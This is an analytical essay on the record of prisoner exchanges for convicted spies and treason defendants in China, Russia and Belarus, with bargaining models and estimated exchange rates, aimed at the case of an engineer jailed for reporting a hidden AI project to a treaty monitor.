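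In November 2024 China and the United States made a larger deal. China released Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, all American citizens. Swidan faced a death sentence on drug charges, while China had imprisoned Li and Leung for espionage, according to Tucker, Madhani and Lee (2024), in *3 Americans held for years in China have been released*. President Joe Biden granted clemency on 22 November to Xu Yanjun, Ji Chaoqun and Jin Shanlin, as Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich (2024), in *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*, report. Xu was the most valuable of them to Beijing. He was a Chinese intelligence officer serving 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets from the American manufacturer GE Aviation. (Jin was not a spy, despite the headline; his case concerned child pornography.)

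China did let some of its own people go as part of that deal. USCIRF (2024), a US government commission on religious freedom, said that three Uyghurs had reportedly come to the United States from China in the exchange. One was Ayshem Mamut, the mother of Nury Turkel, an American lawyer and former member of the commission. The commission referred to people "imprisoned or otherwise trapped" in China, so someone included in a deal was not necessarily in prison. Mamut's case shows that Beijing will sometimes include people from China in a trade with Washington, but it is weak evidence about convicted spies, because she mattered to the United States for her family connection and not for any secret.

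Xu's return gives a clue to what Beijing might accept. The United States had a convicted Chinese intelligence officer to offer, the kind of prisoner that persuaded other governments to release insiders. Washington used him to bring home Americans. If it had also wanted a Chinese source, it would have had to seek that person's release along with that of three Americans whose families already had a claim on its help.

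### The American requests of 2026

President Donald Trump raised the cases of several prisoners with Xi Jinping when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China released one of them, Ezra Jin Mingri, less than two months later, according to Associated Press' *Pastor freed from prison in China weeks after Trump requested his release* (2026). Jin led a prominent underground church, and the authorities had detained him the previous October. An American president's request can evidently help a Chinese religious leader, at least when relations with Washington matter enough to Beijing.

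Youlin Chen, a Boston seismologist who was born in China and became an American citizen, had been detained for nearly two years without a trial when his family went public in July, Tang (2026) reports in *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China*. His wife said she had not been able to speak to him for more than 600 days. Trump had already brought up the case in May. An aide to Trump raised it again during another visit to China in November, along with that of a second American, Min Zin, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says aide raised with Chinese side detention of two Americans* (2026). Both were still waiting for release, although the United States has designated them as wrongfully detained, which gives them priority over a Chinese engineer in any American effort to free prisoners.

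Jimmy Lai has even better-known supporters, including Trump, who had promised to secure his release. Lai, a British citizen who founded the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily*, is 78 and serving 20 years for conspiring to collude with foreign forces and for sedition. Hindustan Times' *Trump casts doubt on Jimmy Lai’s release ahead of Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged Xi had not agreed and spoke of China's hatred of Lai. On 30 November a Hong Kong court was hearing a government bid to seize more than HK$120 million of assets linked to Lai, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets* (2026).

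Lai never had access to secret government work. He is accused of encouraging foreign governments to act against his own, and a treaty reporter would face a similar accusation with stronger evidence. Chinese leaders may be refusing to release him because they are particularly angry at a newspaper owner who challenged Beijing for decades. Still, a leader who resists repeated public requests to free an elderly British citizen would probably need a strong reason to release an unknown Chinese engineer.

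Nationality also makes an exchange harder. Chinese law does not recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily becomes a foreign citizen automatically loses Chinese nationality. An engineer with a security clearance in China is therefore unlikely to have the second passport that helped the treason defendants in the Ankara exchange. Beijing treats Lai as a Chinese citizen even though he also has British citizenship.

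### Convicted of passing secrets, then sent to America

The cases closest to an exchange are those in which China sent its own prisoners abroad on medical parole, which suspends a prison term because of illness but leaves the conviction in place. In practice, the authorities could use it to expel people whom another government had asked for.

The closest Chinese example is Gao Zhan, a sociologist at American University in Washington who had kept her Chinese citizenship and was a permanent resident of the United States. Chinese security officers detained her in Beijing in February 2001. On 24 July a court sentenced her to ten years for spying for Taiwan, and two days later she was flown to the United States. China released Qin Guangguang, another US permanent resident just convicted of spying, at the same time. Secretary of State Colin Powell arrived in Beijing later that week.

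China has therefore released its own citizens very soon after convicting them of espionage. It did not publicly receive a prisoner in return, though the releases gave Powell's visit a better start. But both people had homes in America, and Gao's husband and young son were American citizens. The court also sentenced Qu Wei, a Chinese citizen accused of supplying material to Gao, to 13 years, and he did not leave with her. The Ankara exchange likewise freed an alleged intermediary, Demuri Voronin, but not his alleged source. An engineer who had passed on files would be in the same position as the sources.

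Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur businesswoman, had no foreign residence, though her husband lived in the United States. Chinese police arrested her in August 1999 while she was on her way to meet a US congressional delegation. A court sentenced her to eight years in prison for providing secret information to foreigners, the kind of offence that Article 111 of China's Criminal Law covers. The material included newspaper clippings she had sent to her husband. China let her leave for the United States in March 2005, shortly before Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice arrived in Beijing. Around the same time, Washington announced that it would not sponsor a resolution criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights.

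Kadeer's release is encouraging because she was a Chinese citizen convicted of sending secrets abroad. But her release took more than five and a half years, and the information she sent was public. She had been one of the richest and best-known women in China, and had represented Xinjiang in a national advisory body. An engineer who had disclosed a real programme would have a weaker claim to leniency and would be far less well known.

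The two most famous medical parolees of the 1990s, Wei Jingsheng and Wang Dan, were democracy activists. Wei was an electrician at Beijing Zoo who demanded democracy in wall posters. In 1979 a court convicted him of counter-revolutionary agitation and of giving a foreigner military information about China's war with Vietnam, and he served more than 14 years. But when China put him on a plane to the United States in November 1997, he was in prison for a later conviction of conspiring to subvert the government. President Jiang Zemin had finished a state visit to the United States two weeks earlier.

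Wang, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, followed in April 1998, two months before President Bill Clinton visited China. He was serving 11 years for plotting against the government and had no secrets to reveal. These cases show that American pressure could free a prominent dissident when both governments were preparing for a summit. China was poorer then and wanted to join the World Trade Organization, so the same pressure may achieve less now.

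### The usual penalty for Chinese insiders

Article 113 of China's Criminal Law allows a death sentence for passing on secrets, even for civilians, when the harm to the state is especially serious. In April 2016 state television announced a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at a research institute dealing with codes. It said he had sold about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced another death sentence, for a former engineer at a research institute, and gave only his surname, Liu.

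In November 2008, China executed Wo Weihan, a biomedical scientist convicted of spying for Taiwan, along with a missile expert, Guo Wanjun. Austria, the European Union and the United States had asked China to spare Wo, who had studied and worked in Austria and whose daughters were Austrian citizens. A sponsoring state usually has years to find a suitable prisoner to offer, as the United States had with Sarraff, but a death sentence may not leave it that much time.

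The sources whom the CIA lost between 2010 and 2012 had even less time. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of them and imprisoned others. These insiders had worked for a powerful government that clearly owed them help. American officials may have tried to negotiate for some of the survivors, but a public offer would have confirmed the accusation of spying.

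Prison is the more common outcome when the alleged secrets are minor. Dong Yuyu, a senior journalist at the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, often met foreign diplomats and academics. State security officers detained him in February 2022 after he had lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing. On 29 November 2024 a court sentenced him to seven years for espionage, two days after the White House announced the exchange that freed Swidan, Li and Leung. Dong had been a fellow at Harvard, and American press freedom groups had campaigned for him, so his sentence suggests that a moment of cooperation between the two governments is not enough to free a Chinese citizen accused of spying.

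China may still have traded away a citizen it had convicted of spying without the exchange becoming public. It tries state security cases in closed court and often publishes neither the verdict nor the defendant's full name, so a prisoner could leave without foreign reporters knowing there had been a case. The state the prisoner spied for may also want secrecy, as Poland did about its Belarusian source. Few Chinese exchanges have become public, and most of those happened because a foreign government was seeking its own citizens.

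The record is clearer about what China has been willing to do openly. It released Gao and Kadeer by suspending their sentences, without calling either release a trade or admitting that the charges were wrong. A government trying to help a jailed Chinese engineer would probably do better to ask quietly for medical parole before a summit than to propose a public exchange. It would first have to make sure the engineer was not facing execution.

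## Why does a government agree to a trade, and does trading invite more arrests?

A government agrees to a trade when it values what it gets more than what it gives up, and both governments have to make that judgment at the same time. Trades probably encourage some states to arrest foreigners, though nobody has shown by how much. This concern applies less to a jailed insider, whom the state would have arrested anyway.

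### A simple model of the bargain

The holding state may keep an insider in prison to protect secrets the prisoner may still know, to deter colleagues from doing the same, or to wait for a better offer from another government. Let K be the total value to the holding state of keeping the prisoner, and G the value to it of what the other side offers.

The sponsoring state has its own sum to do. Let P be what the prisoner's release is worth to it, perhaps because it has a duty to a citizen or wants to keep the trust of future sources. Let C be the cost of the offer, such as the anger of a murderer's victims, or the loss of a spy it could have traded for somebody else. A trade is possible only when

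G > K and P > C.

Both sides can gain because they value the same spy differently, as they did with the ten Russian agents in 2010.

Suppose the imaginary engineer has been in prison for three years. The values here are in invented points. The engineer's secrets are old, so protecting them is worth only 10 to the holding state. Deterrence is worth 15 and the chance of a better offer 10, so K, the total value of keeping the engineer in prison, is 35. The sponsoring state has a convicted spy whose return is worth 60 to the holding state. The sponsoring state values keeping the spy at 30 and the engineer's release at 50. A trade would therefore gain the holding state 25 points (60 − 35) and the sponsoring state 20 (50 − 30).

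If the secret is fresh, keeping it in might be worth 40 instead of 10. K then rises to 65, and the spy is no longer enough. The sponsoring state could add a hacker, gaining the holding state 10 and losing 15 itself, and the trade would barely work again. But if the holding state also learns that other engineers are thinking of contacting the monitoring body, and deterrence becomes worth 35, K rises to 85. The sponsoring state then has to offer the holding state more than 15 further points of value while giving up less than 5 of its own.

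| Situation | K | G | C | P | Trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old secrets, spy offered | 35 | 60 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| Fresh secret, spy offered | 65 | 60 | 30 | 50 | No |
| Fresh secret, spy and hacker offered | 65 | 70 | 45 | 50 | Yes |
| Fresh secret and strong wish to deter, spy and hacker offered | 85 | 70 | 45 | 50 | No |
| Old secrets, spy offered, sponsor cares less | 35 | 60 | 30 | 20 | No |

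Nobody can measure these values, and they can differ within one government, as the dispute inside Germany over Krasikov showed. But the model explains why famous dissidents get out more easily than insiders. A dissident usually has no secrets, and one who is well known and ill may be a burden to the holding state, so K can be close to zero or negative.

In the model, campaigners who publicize a case raise P, which makes a sponsor more willing to act. But the holding state can also infer from the publicity that the sponsor will concede more, which gives it a reason to wait.

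### Who sponsors a prisoner who is not a citizen?

The last row of the table describes the most likely problem for an engineer with no foreign passport. American law gives priority to Americans. In December 2020 Congress passed the Levinson Act, named after a former FBI agent who disappeared in Iran in 2007. Its main provision, codified as *Assistance for United States nationals unlawfully or wrongfully detained abroad*, requires the Secretary of State to review the cases of US nationals detained abroad and decide whether each detention is unlawful or wrongful. The possible criteria include credible information that the prisoner is innocent, and signs that the other government is holding the prisoner for being American or to win concessions.

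If the Secretary of State decides that a detention is wrongful, the case moves from the consular service to the Special Presidential Envoy for Hostage Affairs, who has the rank of ambassador. Under the U.S. Code, a "fusion cell" based at the FBI brings together staff from the CIA, the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies, and can recommend to the president ways to free someone. An American prisoner therefore has officials assigned to the case, while a foreign prisoner normally has to interest somebody first.

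The law leaves two small openings. An executive order printed with it in the U.S. Code counts a permanent resident with "significant ties to the United States" as a US national. That might cover an engineer who had worked in California for years before going home, if they had kept their permanent residence. The government can also direct the fusion cell to respond to other hostage-takings abroad in which the United States has a national interest. But a treason conviction would be hard to describe as hostage-taking when the prisoner really did send files abroad. The president can still ask for anyone's release, as Biden did for Kara-Murza, but the Act does not oblige him to.

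Intelligence services have a practical reason to recover their agents, because the people they want to recruit will ask what happened to the last ones. Poland was unusually open about this in April 2026. But an agent cannot go to court to enforce a promise of help. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a couple claimed that the CIA had promised to support them for life in return for spying. The US Supreme Court unanimously barred the claim under an 1870s rule against lawsuits over secret espionage agreements. A treaty reporter would not have even an unenforceable promise. A monitoring body would want future reporters to trust it, but it has no prisoners to trade.

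A government can take in people to whom it owes nothing, as Germany did in August 2024, when eight of the 13 people who flew there from Ankara were not German citizens. Scholz said he had weighed the duty to protect Germans, solidarity with the United States, and the danger to the lives of some of the prisoners. Germany had also been admitting threatened Russian critics of the war since 2022, so receiving a few more fitted its policy.

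The dissidents were useful to Scholz too, because they gave him a moral argument for releasing Krasikov. In the model's terms, they raised P a good deal and added little to K, since Moscow seems to have been content to see some of them go. An engineer from a secret programme would add a lot to K, because Russia would want more in return, and little to P, because a German chancellor might not be able to tell voters what the engineer had done.

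### Finding prisoners to offer

A willing sponsor still needs something the holding state wants. In their October 2025 appeal, Davidis and colleagues tried to show that Western countries had more to offer than people realised. They listed 30 people whom Russia might accept in return for political prisoners, all convicted or charged by Canada, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Sweden or the United States. They include spies, hackers, arsonists, saboteurs, businessmen who broke sanctions to supply the Russian arms industry, public supporters of the Kremlin, and a man who killed Lithuanian border guards.

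The three Russians accept that the sentences on their list are fair. They argue that imprisonment has become like torture for many people in Russia, and that a humane result for them should come before formal justice for the 30. They also say the risk would be minimal, because the freed prisoners would be deported to Russia and unable to continue their crimes. That is convincing for an arsonist, but a hacker could still attack companies abroad from Moscow.

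The list is incomplete, but it is short compared with the more than 1,500 political prisoners the appeal mentions. At the rate of the Ankara exchange, which freed two people for each one sent to Russia, trading 30 prisoners would free 60, or about 4%. Even at the rate of roughly six to one on the Glienicke Bridge in June 1985, it would free only 180. Moscow also may not want all 30. The appeal asks governments to prioritize people whose health or family circumstances make prison unbearable, so a healthy engineer would have to compete with them for a place.

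The Moscow Times' *Nobel Winner Muratov Calls on Foreign Leaders to Exchange Russian Political Prisoners* (2024) describes a proposal by Dmitry Muratov, the Russian newspaper editor who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, to trade Russian political prisoners for pro-Russian prisoners in Ukraine. Ukraine would have to agree, and it has thousands of its own people in Russian custody to get back first.

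A government could also make more arrests. Teleky (2024), in *A New Approach to Hostage Diplomacy*, discusses "rightful detention", a suggestion by Robert O'Brien, a former US hostage envoy. After a foreign state wrongfully detained an American, the Justice Department would arrest that state's nationals in the United States for crimes they had actually committed. The FBI's long surveillance of the ten Russian agents suggests there may well be such suspects. But if prosecutors wait for a diplomatic need before they act, the other side will say that the United States is taking hostages too, and a judge might wonder whether that is true.

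### Paying with sanctions relief

A sponsoring state with no suitable prisoner to trade can offer something else, such as sanctions relief. On 16 September 2026 Belarus freed 25 prisoners after the United States agreed to lift sanctions on the paint maker Lakokraska and the timber group Bellesbumprom, according to KSL's *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting some sanctions*. In March President Lukashenko had ordered the release of 250 prisoners in a larger deal, which included sanctions relief for two state banks, the Finance Ministry and the country's main producers of potash, a fertiliser ingredient. Meduza's *Belarus to free 25 political prisoners in exchange for U.S. lifting sanctions* (2026) reports the US envoy John Coale's count that, by late August, the United States had secured 500 releases and Lukashenko had pardoned another 200 people.

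Those numbers are far larger than any recent spy swap has produced. Sanctions relief suits this kind of bargain because it can be worth a great deal to the holding state and do the sponsor little political harm at home, where few voters have heard of Lakokraska. The sponsor can also lift sanctions a few at a time and reimpose them if the other side breaks its word, but it cannot take back a spy who has gone home. Penalties under an AI treaty could serve the same purpose.

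One of the 25 was Andrei Aliaksandrau, a manager at the news agency BelaPAN, who had been in custody since January 2021 and was serving 14 years on charges that included treason. His release shows that a treason conviction does not always rule a prisoner out of this kind of deal, though he was not an insider.

The United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Belarus because of its repression and its help with the invasion of Ukraine. Once they lift a sanction in exchange for prisoners, they can no longer use it to press for an end to either. According to KSL, the human rights centre Viasna counts 887 people still in prison.

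### The foreigners Russia released in 2025 and 2026

Russia has recently released mostly foreigners to Western countries, which suggests that a foreign passport matters a lot. Marc Fogel, the teacher whose release the United States could not secure in 2024, came home in February 2025, and Washington released Alexander Vinnik, who had run a cryptocurrency exchange. That April, Russia traded Ksenia Khavana, the US-Russian citizen left out of the Ankara exchange, for Arthur Petrov, whom the United States had charged with smuggling electronics. Khavana, who had no secrets, had been convicted of treason for a small donation to a charity that helps Ukraine.

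On 8 January 2026 France and Russia exchanged Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher on conflict resolution, for Daniil Kasatkin, a basketball player. Vinatier had been serving three years in a case over his failure to register as a foreign agent. The United States, France's ally, wanted to try Kasatkin on hacking charges, which he denied. RFE/RL's *Diplomatic Breakthrough* (2026) notes that France and Russia had both recently signalled that they wanted to repair relations.

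The next two Americans came home without a prisoner being released in exchange. Robert Gilman, a former Marine first convicted of assaulting a police officer, was facing eight more years for allegedly attacking guards. His family said he was near death, and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, raised his case in July. The Moscow Times' *Putin Pardons Former U.S. Marine Imprisoned in Russia* (2026) cites US officials as saying Putin had approved a pardon on humanitarian grounds.

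President Trump likewise said the United States gave up nobody for Stephen Hubbard, the retired teacher released on 21 October. But PBS News' *Russia frees American Stephen Hubbard after over 4 years in prison* (2026) reports that Trump had waived new sanctions on Russia the week before and announced a deal to import Russian diesel. Nobody has shown that Hubbard's release was part of a bargain over either. Still, the timing fits a point in RAND's commentary on the Ankara exchange, *Domestic Politics Have Always Affected Hostage Deals* (2024), that a government always gets something for a release, even if only the hope of better relations.

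### Why a trade might encourage arrests

Critics of prisoner exchanges say that each one shows the holding state that it can gain from arrests. The German economist Reinhard Selten formalized this reasoning in 1976 as a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes the game and extends it.

The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and names a ransom. The family makes an offer. If the offer is low, there is some chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage out of anger, and a number *a* between 0 and 1 sets how large that chance is. The family's loss if the hostage dies is *W*. The police catch the kidnapper with probability *q*, and *X* is what the kidnapper then loses after having released the hostage. Working backwards from the end of the game, Selten found that the kidnapper should demand the largest sum the family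 would pay in full. The expected gain from the kidnapping is then

*aW* / (1 + *a*) − *qX*.

A rational kidnapper goes ahead only if this is above zero. If *a* is 0.5 and *W* is 90, the left-hand part is 30. If the police have a 40% chance of catching the kidnapper, and being caught means losing 100, the expected gain is 30 − 40 = −10, so the kidnapping is not worthwhile.

A government that arrests a foreigner need not fear the police, because it controls them. If *q* is zero, the second part of the formula disappears, and the government gains by arresting anyone whom another government will give something up to get back. (A long prison term takes the place of the hostage's death.) Any penalty therefore has to come from other countries. *Combating State Hostage Taking and Wrongful Detention*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, advises the United States to change the incentives of states that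 seize Americans and to make exchanges rarer, while accepting that it will sometimes have to negotiate. Teleky doubts that more sanctions would do much, since Russia, Iran and China are already under heavy ones.

### What studies of kidnapping found

Most of the numerical evidence is about terrorists. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often kidnappers got concessions. Using a statistical model that detects changes in the rate of kidnapping, they estimated how far earlier concessions explained that rate. Kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

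By contrast, *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covered 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001. The United States, which refused to pay, had 225 hostages, more than any other country. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain, which also refused, 137. Hostages from the countries that refused fared worse. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons.

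These totals do not account for how many citizens of each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. If far more Americans than Italians were at risk, a similar number of kidnappings would mean that each American was less likely to be kidnapped. The New America figures are better evidence of what happens to hostages than of whether refusing to pay protects anyone.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, describes a 2015 study in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point found little sign that jihadists picked victims by nationality. Kidnappers often took whoever happened to be nearby. But Loertscher and Milton allowed that ransoms might encourage groups to kidnap more people in general. In that case, citizens of every country would share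 the extra danger, and comparing countries would not reveal it.

Jenkins also looks at prisoner trades. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the kidnapped US ambassador, and several other Latin American governments soon made similar deals. In 1970 the Tupamaro guerrillas in Uruguay demanded 150 prisoners for one American official, and killed him when the government refused. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in both countries, although only Brazil had made concessions. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the kidnapping groups. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, but admits that he is "on soft ground".

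### Do the findings apply to governments?

WYSO's *Foreign governments hold more American hostages than terrorist groups* (2023) reports that foreign governments, not terrorists or criminals, now hold most of the Americans in captivity abroad. A government has a stronger incentive to take captives than a kidnapper does, because it can see travellers' passports at the airport, knows what Washington gave up last time, and can't be broken up the way a gang can.

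Little research directly examines governments that trade prisoners. Stimson Center's *Iran's Strategic Shift in Hostage Diplomacy* notes that nobody has rigorously studied why states practice hostage diplomacy or how to stop them. Mickey Bergman, who negotiates for prisoners' families, told Northam (2024) that the available research shows "complete ambiguity" about whether how cases end affects the number of Americans taken. Bergman is not a neutral witness, because his work depends on making deals, but no study has settled the question in the other direction either.

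The James W. Foley Legacy Foundation, named after a journalist whom the Islamic State murdered, counts Americans who are held hostage or wrongfully detained. Its count fell 42% from its 2022 peak to 46 in July 2024, NPR (2024) reported. During that time the United States made exchanges with Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The foundation's annual count then rose from 54 in 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, to 74 in 2025, according to the foundation's *Bringing Americans Home* (2026). Since 36 people were still in captivity at the end of 2024, about 38 of the 74 were new cases.

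The totals are weak evidence for blaming the rise on the Ankara deal or for citing the earlier fall in defense of exchanges, because they combine many countries and a case may enter the count long after the arrest. Bad relations between two governments could also lead to both the arrests and the trades. Danielle Gilbert, a political scientist who studies hostage-taking, observes in Good Authority that states arrest foreigners for leverage in times of tension.

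Individual cases are more suggestive. Russia arrested Gershkovich less than four months after it got Viktor Bout back for Brittney Griner. The official who, by Gershkovich's account, helps pick the targets probably learned something from the Bout deal.

Prisoners' families answer that refusing to trade hurts people already in prison. Harrison Li, whose father Kai was then in a Chinese prison, said after Griner's release that he knew of no "concrete evidence" that exchanges encourage more hostage-taking. In *Brittney Griner's return reignites debate about prisoner swaps*, he suggested punishing the governments responsible instead, though families complained that the United States had hardly begun to do so. Kai Li came home in the November 2024 exchange.

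People freed in the Ankara exchange have taken a similar view. A year after their release, Oleg Orlov and other former prisoners urged world leaders to keep trying, and regretted that occasional exchanges had replaced a sustained diplomatic effort (diplo.news' *Freiheit ist kein Privileg, sondern ein Recht*). Amnesty International UK welcomed the release of the 16 but called for an end to political repression instead of "bartering human beings" (*Russia prisoner swap releases welcomed*). Few would disagree with that aim, but calling for it does not help a prisoner whose government has no intention of changing.

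### Arrests a state would make anyway

In CSIS's *Biden’s Hostage Diplomacy, Explained*, Gilbert describes hostage diplomacy as aimed at foreigners. If an engineer reported their own government's hidden AI project, the government would arrest them to stop the leak and frighten their colleagues. It would have no reason to expect a foreign state to give anything up for the engineer, and *W* in Selten's formula would be close to zero. Refusing to trade would therefore not have prevented the arrest, and would only have left the engineer in prison.

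Trading may encourage more arrests in Belarus, where most of the prisoners are the country's own citizens. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that Lukashenko trades people and then replaces them with "new hostages". His government can jail anyone for a social media post and gets sanctions relief for each group it releases, so it has an obvious incentive to refill its prisons. It is hard to tell how many of the later arrests were made with a deal in mind, because the repression began long before the deals.

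Treaty reporters would be harder to replace, since few people have both the access and the willingness to report. But once foreign governments were known to trade for them, a holding state might accuse other engineers of contacting the monitoring body on little or no evidence. It could also give real reporters longer sentences to get more in exchange for them. A sponsoring state could reduce the danger by insisting on the release of particular people whose reports it had received, and by never agreeing to terms based on the number of prisoners released.

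Giving up a spy for the engineer creates a separate problem for a Western government. Other spies will learn that they too can expect to go home, and may take more risks. The holding state may also arrest a visiting businessman the next time it wants an agent back, much as Russia recovered Aleksei Dressen by seizing an Estonian officer. The objection to trading therefore still partly applies when the prisoner is an insider, but it concerns the sponsoring state's own travellers and officers. Offering sanctions relief instead would avoid at least the problems caused by sending spies home.

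## How likely is an exchange for a person convicted of treason, and how long is the wait?

An exchange is very unlikely, judging by Russia's recent record. Between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the middle of 2025, Russian courts convicted 774 people of treason, espionage or "confidential cooperation" with foreigners. At least four of them (about 0.5%), all convicted of treason, left prison in exchanges with the West. If the chance of exchange were 0.5% each year, a prisoner with a 15-year sentence could expect to serve about 14.5 years.

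### How many people has Russia convicted?

The fullest figures come from First Department, a legal aid group that Ivan Pavlov founded, and the research centre Parubets Analytics, both of which study court records. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sets Record for Treason and Espionage Convictions in 2025* (2025) reports their count of 774. The official figures are much lower.

| Period | People convicted, First Department | People convicted, official |
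|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 167 | 39 (treason only) |
| 2024 | 385 | 189 |
| 2025 | 478 | 262 |
| January–September 2026 | 487 | Not available |

The total for the 25 years before the invasion was 170. The Insider's *Russia sets record for espionage and treason convictions in 2025* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 468 for 2025, but that count stopped on 10 December.

Memorial gives 111 convictions for the first quarter of 2026 and 162 for the second. These 273 convictions are verdicts. Its half-year total of 284 is higher because it is the number of people convicted, and one verdict can cover several defendants. *Два приговора в день* (2026), from The Moscow Times' Russian service, gives both figures for the third quarter, with 186 verdicts and 203 people. The nine-month totals are therefore 459 verdicts and 487 people.

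Officially, 145 people were convicted of treason in 2024, 23 of espionage and 21 of confidential cooperation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Treason Convictions Hit Post-Soviet Record in 2024* (2025). Pavlov thinks officials are hiding other convictions. In The Insider's *Russia’s Supreme Court reports 460% increase in treason convictions over two years* (2026), he suggests that someone in the presidential administration considered such large numbers damaging to the state and decided to understate them by half.

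Part of the gap may come from how the courts classify cases. Prosecutors often add terrorism charges to a treason case. If court statisticians record each person under one main offence, some of these people will appear in the terrorism figures instead. UNITED24 Media counts 104 such cases in 2024. The gap that year was 196 people, so almost half of it would remain even if all 104 were recorded under terrorism. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the courts' Judicial Department has taken its statistics offline.

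### Ksenia Karelina, April 2025

Three of the four exchanged prisoners, Vladimir Kara-Murza, Kevin Lik and Demuri Voronin, left in the Ankara exchange. (German Moyzhes, who also faced a treason charge, had not yet stood trial.) The fourth was Ksenia Karelina, whom some reports call Ksenia Khavana.

Karelina, a former ballet dancer from the Urals, moved to the United States in 2015 and became a citizen in 2021, RFE/RL (2025) reports. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, she gave just over $50 to Razom for Ukraine, an American charity that provides medical and humanitarian aid. The Russian authorities arrested her in early 2024 while she was visiting her family in Yekaterinburg. The Moscow Times' *Russia Frees U.S.-Russian Dual National Ksenia Karelina in Prisoner Swap* (2025) dates the arrest to January, but Michigan Public (2025) puts it in February. The authorities first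 charged her with petty hooliganism, then accused her of treason over the donation. A court sentenced her to 12 years in August, and she lost her appeal that autumn.

President Putin pardoned her, and on 10 April 2025 Russia exchanged her at Abu Dhabi airport for Arthur Petrov, whom Cyprus had arrested at the request of the United States. CIA director John Ratcliffe negotiated the exchange with the head of the FSB, and the United Arab Emirates mediated. On the same day, American and Russian delegations arrived in Istanbul for talks on normalising the work of their embassies.

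Karelina, Kara-Murza, Lik and Voronin all had a second passport, so their cases are a poor guide to the chances of an engineer with only a Russian one.

No later treason case seems to belong on the list. Laurent Vinatier, Robert Gilman and Stephen Hubbard, all released in 2026, had faced other charges.

### From 0.5% to a yearly chance

Four out of 774 is 0.5%, but this slightly understates the rate for treason, because the 774 include people convicted of other offences. Treason made up 68% of convictions in 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. If the share was about 70% throughout, about 540 of the 774 were convicted of treason, and four out of 540 is 0.7%. Alternatively, keeping all 774 and also counting Gershkovich, who was convicted of espionage, gives 0.6%. Neither correction changes the rate much.

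Time matters more, because many of the 774 had been in prison for only a few months since their conviction and Russia had had little time to exchange them. A yearly rate accounts for this by dividing the number of exchanges by the total years all the prisoners have served.

UNITED24 Media's figures allow a rough calculation. The courts convicted 167 people in 2023, about 30 a month in 2024 and 232 in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 15 for 2022. By the end of June 2025, an average prisoner from 2022 had been in prison for 2.9 years since conviction, one from 2023 for two years, one from 2024 for one year and one from 2025 for three months. The total is

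15 × 2.9 + 167 × 2 + 360 × 1 + 232 × 0.25 ≈ 800 prisoner-years.

Four exchanges in 800 prisoner-years is 0.5% a year. This matches the simple share only because the average prisoner had served about one year.

The rate has since fallen. Radio Svoboda reported in September 2026 that the courts had handed down at least 1,372 guilty verdicts since the invasion. By mid-2026 the prisoners had served a combined 1,800 years or so, and still only four had been exchanged, so the chance of exchange was about 0.2% a year. Another large deal could raise it again, since three of the four left on the same day.

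Exchange has not been much more likely for other political prisoners. The Ankara exchange freed 12 people with Russian citizenship, equal to about 0.8% of the political prisoners Davidis and colleagues counted in Russia more than a year later. Up to a quarter of the Moscow Helsinki monitors who were punished left through deals, but the monitors were a small and famous group.

### Most of these prisoners are not insiders

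The engineer would be unusual among people convicted of treason in Russia. Meduza's *A grim new record* (2025) reports First Department's finding that the charges "are almost always brought against people who had no access to state secrets". The largest group of defendants is Russians with no apparent political activity, such as students, teachers, industrial workers and IT specialists. Prosecutors often rely on small donations or on contact with an undercover agent.

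Insiders' chances could be better or worse than these people's, because a foreign government may owe them something but they also know secrets. The official figures for 2025 give a very rough idea of what share of those convicted are insiders. Of 219 people convicted of treason, five were civil servants and 12 were military personnel, or about 8% together. Some of the soldiers may have tried to change sides and had no secrets to pass on, while a scientist at a state institute may not count as a civil servant. If 8% is about right for the whole period, insiders had served about 140 of the 1,800 prisoner-years, and none of them is known to have left in an exchange.

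The record of 140 prisoner-years without an exchange is too short to prove that their chance is zero. If the true chance were 2% a year, there would still be a 6% probability of seeing no exchanges over that many prisoner-years. A chance of 10% a year would be very hard to reconcile with the record.

The older record is a little more encouraging. Of the 170 people convicted between 1997 and 2021, three (1.8%) left in the 2010 exchange: Igor Sutyagin, Sergei Skripal and Alexander Zaporozhsky. American officials found few candidates then, and a similar search today would find many more.

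Arseniy Konovalov, a former employee of the Russian foreign ministry, could be a candidate for exchange. A Moscow court sentenced him to 12 years in December 2025. The Express Tribune's *Former Russian diplomat sentenced to 12 years for passing secrets* (2025) reports the FSB's claim that he sold secrets to US intelligence during a long posting in the United States. If this is true, Washington owes Konovalov more than it owed Karelina, although Karelina had the advantage of being an American citizen.

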